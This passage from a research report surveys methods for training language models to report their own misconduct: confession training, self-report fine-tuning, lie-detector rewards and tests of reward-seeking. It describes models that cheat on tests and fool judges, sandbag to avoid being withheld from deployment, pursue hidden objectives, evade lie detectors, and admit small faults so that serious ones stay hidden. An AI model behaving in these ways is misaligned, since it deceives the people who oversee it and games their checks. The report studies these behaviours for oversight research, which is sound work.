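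Chandna and colleagues distinguish this kind of user feedback from the judgments of paid annotators, which standard RLHF relies on. Users reward what pleases them, while a developer can give annotators instructions, time and evidence. Either kind of training could include requests for justification. A user might give a comforting explanation a thumbs-up, or an annotator might compare two accounts without seeing the log.

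### Nobody appears to have tested this directly

No published study appears to have trained a model on judges' approval of its answers to "why should we trust you?" and then measured whether those answers became less informative. The claim that they would is an inference from related tasks.

Researchers have come closer by training models to explain their decisions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes details of a prompt to see which ones alter the model's decision, then rewards the model for mentioning those details and leaving out the rest. Because the reward is for accuracy, this doesn't show what rewarding approval would do, but it does show that explanations can be rewarded without relying on a judge's impression.

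Most reward models have no such test. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a reward model that reads only text can't distinguish an explanation of the AI's actual reasoning from a story made up afterwards. It may therefore favour the more plausible explanation over the more faithful one.

The shopping experiments best support the inference. In them, the assistant knew something that the judge couldn't see, and the judge rated the answer before finding out. An overseer who approves an agent's account without reading the log is in much the same position. The main uncertainties are whether models treat questions about themselves the way they treat questions about products, and whether a developer's other rewards for honesty would outweigh the effect.

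Training may affect how a model responds to justification requests even if none appear in the training data. In *RLHS*, training on immediate ratings in the shopping task also made models do worse on general tests of truthfulness. But Africa and Pfau found that the effects of training on false reasoning spread only weakly to other kinds of dishonesty, so it is hard to say how far the effect would reach.

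Researchers could test this directly. They could keep complete logs of an agent's work on a set of tasks, ask it to account for its conduct, and train one copy on verdicts from judges who can see the logs and another on verdicts from judges who can't. They could then compare how often each copy gives reassurance after good and bad conduct on new tasks.

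## What training does when only the honesty of the report is rewarded

A model that has broken a rule will usually lose reward if it says so. In December 2025 OpenAI published a method meant to remove that cost. After its main answer, the model gives a confession, a separate report on its own conduct that earns reward only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the training, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

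1. The model answers a request, and training rewards the answer for the usual mixture of qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and style.
2. A system message, which carries instructions from the developer and not the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It assesses whether the answer met each of them, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
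4. A separate reward model, acting as the judge, scores how complete and accurate the report is.
5. The training algorithm applies this score only to the report. The answer keeps whatever reward it has already earned.

A model that cheated to pass a test therefore keeps its reward for passing and can earn more by admitting that it cheated. Barak, Wu and colleagues, who worked on the method, compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself.

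The judge rates the evidence in the report, so it doesn't need a label showing whether the answer broke a rule. Developers can therefore add confessions to almost any training task instead of building special tests. But a judge without the right answer can also rate a false report as honest, so training could in principle make confessions more convincing without making them more accurate, as happened with the arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

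### When honesty pays

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model can fool the judge. They argue that honesty will still earn the most reward as long as the judge verifies honest reports more often than it accepts false ones.

In their example, a model faces a programming problem so hard that a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Cheating therefore gets the model more reward on average. Suppose a false denial would also fool the judge of the model's confession half the time. The model can point to the trick in its own code, so an honest report might convince the judge more than half the time, even though an honest solution would have failed 90% of the time.

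The idealised training formula from Shapira and colleagues shows how much the size of the gap matters. In an invented example, a model that has cheated admits it 20% of the time at the start of training, and each report the judge accepts earns a reward of 1.

| Judge accepts an honest admission | Judge accepts a false denial | Admissions after training at strength 5 | Admissions after training at strength 10 |
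|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| 55% | 50% | 24% | 29% |
| 40% | 50% | 13% | 8% |

With a judge that often rejects honest admissions, the same method trains the model to deny.

Barak and colleagues expect the condition to hold because admissions are easy to check. The judge only has to confirm the fault the model reported, whereas someone grading the answer has to search for every possible fault. They also expect deliberate, serious misconduct to be the easiest kind to prove, since the model has information about what it did.

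The condition also depends on confessions not reducing the reward for the main answer. If the developer in the first row took 0.4 off that reward whenever the model confessed, an honest report would be worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 for a denial. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions could become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because such training favours models that hide their misconduct as well as models that behave well.

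Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar condition on small models. In one task, a model had to say whether a Python function was correct. "Correct" earned a fixed reward, *b*, whether or not it was true. "Buggy" earned a reward, *r*, but only if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed. If *p* is the share of the model's proposed inputs that make the function fail, honesty about a buggy function earns *pr* on average, so it should earn more than answering "correct" when *pr*/*b* is above 1. If *p* is 0.735 and *b* is 0.5, for example, *r* would have to be more than 0.68.

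The prediction held up well across code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run that started above the threshold ended with the model almost always bluffing. Some runs that started slightly below it also stayed honest, because the model became better at finding proof before bluffing became dominant. When the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate but without checking the proof, every run below the threshold collapsed into bluffing. After such a collapse in one of the logic tasks, a probe could still read the right answer from the model's activations, so the model was bluffing rather than ignorant.

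Training at a higher ratio first and then cutting the reward also helped. With this approach, one model stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92. When the researchers used 0.92 from the beginning, it was at most 47% honest after 160 steps.

Rewarding negative reports too heavily caused the opposite error. At a reward ratio of 2, two code models still recognised correct programs about as often as they had before training. At a ratio of 3, one recognised only 45% of correct programs and the other only 52%. Bottman and Oblomkov's models were assessing other people's code rather than their own conduct, but the result suggests that a developer who rewards confessions too heavily will get false confessions.

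### What OpenAI found

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke it into cheating, disobeying instructions, inventing facts or scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't show how often a misbehaving model confesses. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it hid or missed 8.8% of its misconduct. If it misbehaved in only a tenth of them, it hid or missed 44%. Assuming the model never confesses falsely, a clean report would have a likelihood ratio of about 11 in the first situation and 2.3 in the second. To rely on clean reports, an overseer needs to know how often the model hides or misses the particular kind of misconduct in question when it occurs.

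In the most informative experiment, OpenAI asked the model for texts in which each sentence had a set number of words. A single judge that was bad at counting rewarded both the answers and the confessions, and the model learned to fool it. For example, in a chef's letter that was supposed to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its actual length.

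As training continued, the judge caught fewer of the failures in the model's main answers, but the model confessed to more of them, eventually nearly all. Its answers became more misleading while its reports became more honest, under the same judge. This is good evidence that the reward for a report can work separately from the reward for the answer.

It is also a favourable case, because even a poor counter can check a sentence once the model has said that its length is wrong. The researchers didn't repeat the training without the reward for confessions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement that reward caused. The chef letter's confession honestly admitted that the sentences had the wrong lengths, but it gave a generous account of the method by presenting the false labels as part of an attempt to comply.

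In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model already rarely reported misbehavior in those cases. It did make the model more likely to report failing a specific objective when it had misbehaved. Before training, the model had often reported only that it was unsure.

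The gain is modest, and it may come as much from more careful checking as from greater honesty. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke misconduct in the answer, which doesn't necessarily give the model a reason to hide it afterwards. If the model wasn't lying in its reports before this training, the training had little room to make them more honest.

Results varied between tests, and one appeared to get worse. In the sandbagging test, which measures deliberate underperformance, the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it was less likely to confess fully. In most cases counted as failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but the missing reason matters most to an overseer, because wrong answers alone could be honest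 mistakes.

### Honest confusion and questions nobody asked

OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an error the model hadn't noticed. Rewarding honesty can't fix this, since a model can only confess to what it recognises. The database agent at the start of this report would not have confessed, because it believed its repair had worked.

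Training that rewards a model only for reporting its beliefs honestly gives it no reason to form those beliefs fairly. Mythos 5 persuaded itself that its targets were simulated, using arguments that consistently favoured carrying on. If it had then reported that it stayed within the exercise, a judge might have classed the false report as honest confusion, even though biased reasoning had produced it.

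A confession also follows a fixed form, so the model may truthfully answer everything it asks and still leave out something the form's designers never thought of. Asking about unstated goals and difficult judgement calls makes the form cover more, but the model still decides what counts as an unstated goal or a difficult call.

Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage of reading the chain of thought, where a model may mention a plan that nobody knew to ask about. A chain of thought can also show how the model reached an action, while a confession focuses on whether the action broke an instruction. In their early tests, a monitoring model often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of those tests were about whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, which isn't what confessions are for, so the comparison was somewhat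 unfair to them.

Confessions have the advantage of not requiring readable reasoning. OpenAI found that they still worked when the model answered without any chain of thought. This matters more now than in 2025. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning.

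When a developer has both a confession and the chain of thought, it makes sense to compare them. If the confession leaves out something the chain of thought plainly states, an overseer can follow up on the discrepancy, much as police do with evidence that a suspect doesn't know they have.

### Teaching a model to admit factual errors

*Spilling the Beans* used much less training and no judge. It fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 of the paper's short exchanges in which an assistant says whether its own answer was true, half with correct answers and half with false ones. The paper calls this self-report fine-tuning.

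They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, although that cost far more. In another, it tutored a user while trying to obtain the user's email address. They instructed it to keep the objective confidential. In control runs, it had only the ordinary task.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. Before fine-tuning, the model always denied having a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. After fine-tuning, its F1 rose to 0.98, and it falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of control runs.

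Questioning also recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details across the four tasks, compared with none before. Starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking more open ones helped, because the model tended to build on its first admission. When the researchers opened with "What is your secret objective?", they got more denials and refusals.

The fine-tuned model had learned to admit misconduct, but it was just as likely as before to complete its hidden objective and evade a monitor. Because the questions were about its objective, it admitted having one even in runs where it had failed to carry the objective out.

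Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives. Booking expensive flights is against the user's wishes but not obviously harmful, so some denials of harm were defensible. The researchers also suspect that RLHF has made models reluctant to call themselves harmful or unsafe. An overseer will probably learn more by asking whether a model had a hidden objective than by asking whether it did harm.

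These figures come only from tests in which the hidden objectives were written in the model's instructions, where it could reread them while answering. A model that acquired an objective in training has no such text to consult and might be unable to put the objective into words.

Part of the effect may come from reduced obedience rather than greater honesty. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, fine-tuning reduced the model's compliance with the developer from 72% to 61%. The order to keep the objective secret was one of those instructions, so a less obedient model would reveal more. The researchers think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

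Other experiments in the paper suggest what makes such training work. When the researchers supplied the false answers and trained the model only on the admissions, questioning no longer recovered any details of the hidden objectives. The model was already good at spotting errors in those exchanges, so the training had little to correct. On very hard questions that the model reliably got wrong, the training worked much better when the admissions matched the model's beliefs than when they matched the truth. Developers who punish sincere mistakes in self-reports may therefore be teaching something other than honesty.

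In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion and secret geopolitical loyalties. Further training against confessing made the models acknowledge their behaviour less often on questions they hadn't seen. The experiment didn't include self-report fine-tuning, so we don't know which kind of training would have the stronger effect on a model that received both.

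Confessions and self-report fine-tuning both change the parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, which may have caused the loss of obedience. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that is switched off while the model works. Developers can make the reporter as suspicious as they like without affecting the model's other behaviour.

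### Training with a lie detector

Developers can also use a lie detector to decide which answers deserve reward. This might teach the model to tell the truth, or to tell lies that the detector misses.

*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports an experiment with 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contained some facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the facts. The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the conversations and used it to flag suspicious answers for simulated human raters. The raters preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, but preferred the truth to a flagged lie 88% of the time. The researchers then trained Llama models on these preferences.

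Those percentages correspond to a reward of 2 for an unflagged lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a flagged lie. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, and the model can't predict which ones, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*. Honesty should then have a higher average reward than lying once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

In practice, the detector had to be much better than that. GRPO is a training method in which a model keeps writing new answers and learns from their scores. When the detector caught 60–70% of lies, models trained this way lied more than 85% of the time. Their lies almost always got past the detector, so they must have learned which ones would pass. When the detector caught more than 80% of lies, the trained models lied less than 25% of the time.

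Models trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, lied about half as often on average as those trained with GRPO, probably because they had fewer chances to discover which lies the detector missed. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger penalty for departing from the original, honest model cut the rate of lying under GRPO from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. *Avoiding AI Deception* recommends using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies.

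*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026) extended the method to larger models. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. The trend was reliable only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and the researchers ran few experiments at the largest size. Larger models seem to do better partly because they lie less before this stage of training.

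In another test, rejecting every flagged answer instead of sending it to a more expensive and reliable rater produced no significant increase in deception. Skipping that rater would make the method much cheaper.

The detector's false alarms are a more serious practical problem. At its most sensitive settings, a detector trained on text from other models wrongly flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. Detectors trained on a different set of lies also raised many false alarms. For Qwen models, the false alarm rate exceeded 30% even when the detectors caught only 90% of lies. Developers would therefore need to train the detector on known lies of the same kind as those they hope to prevent.

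All of these lies contradicted facts in the conversation, so the results may not carry over to a model's statements about its motives. The detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested on lies learned in training fell far short of the recommended 90%. The scaling study did not include models that reason before answering.

FAR.AI's researchers used the detector only to label answers, and didn't make its score part of the reward. Rewarding the model based on the score gives it a more direct reason to evade the detector. *The Obfuscation Atlas* tested this in a coding task where models naturally learned to cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. Some models remained honest, while others learned to evade the detector, in some cases through changes in the activations it reads. Related work suggests that a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model can prevent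 this evasion. As with interview questions, developers should keep some detectors out of training so they can use them to audit the model afterwards.

### Heavier training and released models

No published test appears to show whether confessions stay honest after as much training as commercial models receive, or after a model is released. OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. Barak and colleagues want to add confessions to all of the company's reinforcement learning, so that training for honesty grows along with training for ability.

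*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives some reason to worry about heavier training. The researchers examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, to find out whether the model was doing what its developers wanted or what it thought the grader would reward.

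To find out, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on invented documents. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the others, the two preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
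|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty earned reward, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Confession training would appear to work on such a model, because the training rewards honest reports and the model would give them. The overseer couldn't tell from those reports whether the model would stay honest once it believed that nobody was grading its honesty, or that an admission would have consequences.

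Højmark and colleagues studied promises rather than confessions, and a released model would also have had safety training. But researchers could apply their method directly to confessions by convincing one copy of a confession-trained model that graders reward clean reports and another that graders reward honest ones, then comparing how often each admits to known misconduct.

### Confessing to small faults

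A model might also learn to admit minor faults so that overseers are less likely to suspect it of hiding a serious one. This is harder to catch than a false denial, because everything in the report may be true.

A commenter on Barak and colleagues' article explains why the condition that honesty earns more reward than dishonesty might fail here. A model might commit misconduct that a human would struggle to notice, such as tampering with a measurement, but report only what a human would have found from easily visible signs. If the model names a mostly harmless fault as the worst thing it did, the judge can easily verify that fault. But to verify that nothing worse happened, the judge would have to examine all of the original work, which confessions were supposed to avoid.

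Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has tampered with a measurement and also ignored a formatting rule. The judge would discover the tampering on its own 2% of the time, and would misunderstand and reject a full account of it 10% of the time. The model can choose among three reports.

| Report | Chance that the judge accepts it |
|---|---|
| "I followed every instruction." | 50% |
| "I ignored the formatting rule." | 98% |
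| "I ignored the formatting rule and tampered with the measurement." | 90% |

The full confession scores much higher than the denial, so Barak and colleagues' condition holds as stated. But the partial confession scores higher than both. Full honesty scores highest only if the judge is more likely to discover a hidden fault than to reject a true account of it. When misconduct is subtle, discovery is less likely and rejection more likely.

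A developer could add a bonus for the most serious fault that a report proves. In this example, a bonus of about 9% of the normal reward would be enough to make full confession the best choice. But the right amount would vary with the difficulty of the case, and Bottman and Oblomkov's results show what can happen when the reward for bad news is too high.

The sandbagging test is the closest example in OpenAI's results. The model admitted to wrong answers but left out the more serious part, which was the reason for them. Nothing indicates that it did this to gain trust, and in some cases the judge may only have wanted a more explicit statement.

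*Spilling the Beans* offers some evidence against the objection. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a decoy, an innocent second objective that it could admit to if pressed. On three of the four tasks, the fine-tuned model revealed as many details of its real objective as it had without the decoy. It mentioned the decoy in 10–32% of the interrogations.

The decoy worked much better against another method of questioning, in which the researchers forced Claude Sonnet 4 to begin its reply with a phrase such as "My secret objective is". The model usually completed the sentence with the decoy instead of its real objective. It mentioned the decoy in at least 97% of interrogations, and on three of the tasks the share of real details it revealed fell by 40–48%.

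These models were given a decoy, and no reward taught them when to use it. The objection concerns models that discover the tactic during long training, which nobody seems to have tested. A direct test would use tasks with both a minor and a serious fault known to the researchers, and track how often the report mentions each as training proceeds. If admissions of minor faults rose while admissions of serious ones stayed level or fell, the model would be learning which confessions are safe to make.
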